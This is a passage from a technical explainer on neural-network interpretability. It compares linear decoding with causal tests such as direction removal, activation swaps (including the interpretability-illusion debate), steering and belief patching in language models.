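The first direction contributes 25 to the output variance and the second only 0.25. A variable that u₁ copies would have an explained share of 0.04%, yet it would determine almost all of the output variance. The explained share doesn't reflect this because it leaves out the downstream weights.

Trained networks show milder versions of this. In the networks Lampinen and colleagues studied, the hard property explained only about 5% of the variance but determined one of the two outputs. By contrast, massive activations can account for most of a layer's variance, but replacing them with their average does little harm.

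### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence of what a brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information, whereas decoding shows only that the information is there.

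The best argument for the dictum is that downstream neurons could also read linearly decodable information in one step, so a linear decoder can stand in for the brain's own readout. Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear readout is biologically plausible, but they object that linear decoders are "greedy" and will use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one fMRI study, for example, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion, even though most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Decoders can also miss information that a region represents. Single-neuron recordings show that some face-sensitive regions in macaques strongly represent face identity, but a decoder could not recover it from fMRI.

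A correlation between decoding and behaviour is some evidence that the brain uses the decoded information, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. In a shape-discrimination experiment, researchers could decode shape category from both early visual cortex and a later region. In the later region alone, decoding succeeded on trials that people got right and failed on trials they got wrong. But a region can carry information that correlates with behaviour while the brain uses another copy elsewhere. Ritchie and colleagues therefore want a psychological model that uses the structure of the activity to predict behaviour, such as slower responses to stimuli that lie closer to the decoder's boundary.

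Part of their argument applies only to brain scans. A voxel averages over many neurons, so a classifier may exploit accidents of sampling that aren't available to any neuron. In an artificial network, the decoder gets the same numbers as the next layer, which usually rescales them and then applies a linear map. This makes the case for the dictum stronger in networks, but successful decoding still shows only that the network could use the information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

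### Removing the decoded part

The simplest removal deletes one direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the mean activation vector, the new vector is

x′ = x − v vᵀ(x − μ)

The researcher then runs the rest of the network on x′ and measures how much worse its answers get. This tests whether later layers need the information deleted at this point in the network.

Deleting the direction of the decoder's weights from the activations can leave most of the information about the variable intact. For example, 24 units might each carry the variable with weight 1 and have uncorrelated residuals, with variance 1 in half of the units and 0.1 in the other half. The best decoder then scores 0.99. After the deletion, a newly fitted decoder still scores 0.91, mainly by using the noisier units.

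Deleting the pattern vector removes all the linear information, but it can also remove much else. In the earlier layer, where unit 1 carries the number plus the language signal and unit 2 carries only the language signal, the pattern vector is (1, 0). Deleting it removes unit 1 and therefore 51% of the variance, although the number explains only 1%. If the network then fails, the cause may be the loss of the language signal in unit 1.

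A more precise method reads with the decoder and subtracts along the pattern:

x′ = x − p ẑ

Here ẑ is the decoder's output minus its mean, and p is the pattern obtained by applying Haufe and colleagues' conversion to the decoder's weights. In the example, this removes the number and leaves the language signal intact in both units. With a least-squares decoder, no linear information about the variable remains, and the fraction of variance removed equals the explained share divided by the decoding score.

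If removing the decoded part doesn't change the network's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. The network may have copies of the variable at other tokens, in other layers or in a nonlinear form that the removal leaves in place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that normally inactive backup components may also take over. A clear effect is more informative, especially when the decoded part explains little of the variance, because removing it then changes the activations very little. A good control is to remove another variable that explains a similar share of the variance.

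In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether linear decoders can predict which units a network needs, using four image-recognition networks (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). Linear decoders identify highly selective units as the most important, but in earlier work removing such units had reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Hayne and colleagues systematically removed groups of units and found only a weak relationship between the units that decoders identified and those whose removal reduced performance. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity was a better predictor. This may partly reflect the method, since setting a unit to zero changes a very active unit more than a quiet one. Replacing activations with their mean avoids that problem. Hayne and colleagues suggest that decoders are somewhat useful because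 the units they identify overlap with those that matter to the network.

### Swapping its value between inputs

A swap keeps the information in place but changes its value. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, records the activation vectors x_b and x_s, and replaces the base vector with

x_b + v vᵀ(x_s − x_b)

If the network uses the variable along v, swapping in the source input's value should change the output as if the base input had that value. The two inputs should differ only in that variable, because otherwise the swap may transfer something else.

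Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show how a swap can work for the wrong reason. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Unit 1 carries the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and v has equal weights on units 1 and 2. The swap changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful swap should produce this output, but here the effect comes through unit 2, which does nothing in normal runs. The direction v combines unit 1, which differs between inputs but is disconnected from the output, with unit 2, which is dormant but can affect the output.

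They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model should name the person who receives something. They swapped activations along one direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name. They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it has the desired effect on the output. One search covered the 3,072 hidden units of a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. These units feed into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations cannot affect the block's output. Another covered the residual stream, the running sum of all the blocks' outputs.

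| What they swapped | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

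The first score is the average fraction by which the swap reduces the difference between the two names' logits, so a score above 100% means the preference reverses. Makelov and colleagues call the result in the feed-forward block an "interpretability illusion" because the direction has a large effect, but most of that effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. They consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation.

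Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, unit 3 normally carries the signal, but its direction also has a disconnected part. Swapping along the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, while swapping along only the connected part changes it from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction need not avoid them. They also read the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right and their own work on another model had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit score by arguing that several components often share a task, so one component can matter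 without flipping the answer alone. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part does not by itself make a direction misleading. It is more telling that swapping the whole block has no useful effect, as the first row of the table shows. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effects of swapping the part and the whole as a general check. Swapping the whole activation vector involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. On this account, the rest of the feed-forward block contributed roughly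 −55%. The effect of the residual-stream direction also exceeded that of the whole, by 17 percentage points.

A low share makes larger excesses possible. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, Δ the difference between the source and base vectors, and θ the angle between g and Δ. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by about |g||Δ| cos θ. The single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between g and Δ, and swapping along it changes the output by |g||Δ|(1 + cos θ)/2. The ratio of the two is

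(1 + 1/cos θ) / 2

If only 2% of the squared length of Δ lies along g, then cos θ is 0.14 and one direction can have four times the effect of the whole vector.

Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS trained in the usual way had 3.0 times the effect of the whole-vector swap on movie reviews, measured at the last state before the output in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained DAS to match the whole-vector effect, it came close across fourteen models. A direction from an ordinary decoder avoids this bias because it is fitted without using the effect on the output. Comparison with the whole vector doesn't catch every misleading swap, since both swaps in the three-unit network change the output from 1 to 5.

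### Moving along a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes as it would if the decoded variable had increased. This tests whether the network responds to the direction, but not whether the direction normally determines the output.

A step along the pattern vector changes the activations in the way they normally change with the variable. A step along the decoder's weights is the shortest one that changes the decoder's output by a given amount, but it may not resemble a normal change. In the layer where unit 1 carries the number plus the language signal, an English sentence with the number 3 has activations (13, 10). A step of (2, 0) along the pattern vector raises the decoded number to 5 and gives (15, 10), the activations for an English sentence with the number 5. A step of (1, −1) along the decoder's weights also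 raises the decoded number to 5, but it gives (14, 9), which no sentence produces. This step also changes the language signal in unit 2, so any effect on the network's output may have nothing to do with the number.

The pattern step is also the shortest step that changes the decoder's output by 1, if we measure distance relative to the normal spread of the activations. Minimising dᵀC⁻¹d over all such steps d gives the same pattern p as the conversion from weights.

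Even a step along the pattern vector can be too long. When a variable explains 2% of the variance, raising it by one standard deviation moves the activations by about 14% (√0.02) of their typical distance from the mean. A step as long as that typical distance therefore moves the variable by about seven standard deviations. Choosing the step size in units of the variable avoids this.

If the activations follow a curve as the variable changes, a straight step between two normal activations can pass through abnormal ones. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activations with successive points between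 two averages, either along the curve or along a straight line. The points on the curve moved the model's answers through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between the averages with distances between the model's output distributions. The correlation for the months was 0.89 when they measured distance along the curve and 0.53 when they measured it along straight lines. The correlations for the ages were 0.999 and 0.36. This supports following the curve, but the experiment replaced the whole activation vector, so it doesn't show that a small decoded part could control the output alone.

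### Decodable quantities that the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested decoded quantities in small transformers trained on a task with an obvious candidate algorithm. Each input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the model must report that digit of N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. One way to find the digit is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. Darade and Thorat's three ten-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

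Linear decoders recovered these quantities at plausible places. At the token for D, the held-out R² was 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N/B^D, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for a linear fit from the raw values of N, B and D. However, the quantities were already substantially decodable in the untrained networks. Memorisation may also have contributed to the score of 1.00, since B^D had only a few dozen distinct values in these data and shuffled cross-validation put the same values in the training and test folds.

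To test what the output uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from reading the token for D. Blocking this in every layer reduced accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. The output therefore depends mainly on what it reads from the token in the early layers.

They then kept the connection but replaced the signal it carried with the one it would have carried for another input, the donor. Each donor differed from the original input in only one of the three values and had a different correct answer.

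| Value that differed in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Only changing D in the donor affected the answer, although decoders could read quantities at this token that depend on N, B and D. If the output had relied on N/B^D from this token, changing N or B should also have affected the answer. A search for the most important connections also found that information about the three values reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. Keeping 28% of the connections between token positions, and only some of their layers, preserved 93.4% accuracy.

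This is strong evidence about what information the model uses from the token for D to produce its output. Darade and Thorat do not conclude that the model never carries out the arithmetic, because they did not work out how the output positions combine the three values. The model could still use the same quantities at those positions.

### Patching beliefs in a hidden Markov model

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found decoded quantities that influence a model's output. They gave Qwen-3-1.7B, a pretrained language model, token sequences from four-state hidden Markov models. For each position, they computed the correct belief state and fitted a ridge decoder to predict it from the top principal components of the activations. They fitted the decoder on 80% of 4,096 sequences and tested it on the rest.

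They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs favoured different states and tried three patches, each more specific than the last:

- The **full patch** replaces the whole activation vector at one position with the vector from the other sequence.
- The **subspace patch** replaces only the part within the top k principal components.
- The **decoder patch** makes the smallest change within those components that gives the decoder's output the other sequence's belief.

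If U contains the k components, M the decoder's weights on them, r the target belief and r̂ the decoder's current output, the decoder patch adds

Δx = U M⁺ (r − r̂)

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M. This is a step along the decoder's weights, though only within the leading components.

With k = 8 out of 2,048 dimensions, all three patches moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the target belief. This held both when the latest token nearly identified the hidden state and when the model had to combine evidence from many tokens. These results are weaker evidence that the model uses beliefs as an intermediate step, because the correct next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief. In late layers, changing the decoded belief may simply change the prediction the model is about to make.

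Comparing the belief with simpler statistics helps to rule this out. Predictions based only on the latest token were highly decodable in both kinds of sequence. When the latest token was informative, patching these predictions steered the output almost as well as patching the belief, but it had essentially no effect when the model had to combine evidence over time. The most effective patches overall used a prediction rule based on the last few tokens rather than the exact belief. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model approximates the optimal calculation over a limited window.

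The study also contains cases like Darade and Thorat's. In layers 0 to 2, beliefs that depended on many tokens were already highly decodable, but even the full patch failed. Later layers may have recomputed the belief from earlier positions, which a patch at one position leaves unchanged. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was highly decodable but the full patch failed altogether. Both studies support Hayne and colleagues' conclusion about single units, that decodability is a poor predictor of an intervention's effect.

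Dai and colleagues restricted their decoder to the top principal components to focus on features the model uses, but the amount of variance a component explains does not establish whether the model uses it. In a test with three hidden states, decoding from nine components scored high only in the early and late layers, while decoding from 243 components was nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards. In the middle layers, much of the information about the belief therefore lay outside the leading components, so patches limited to eight components cannot test whether the model uses that information.
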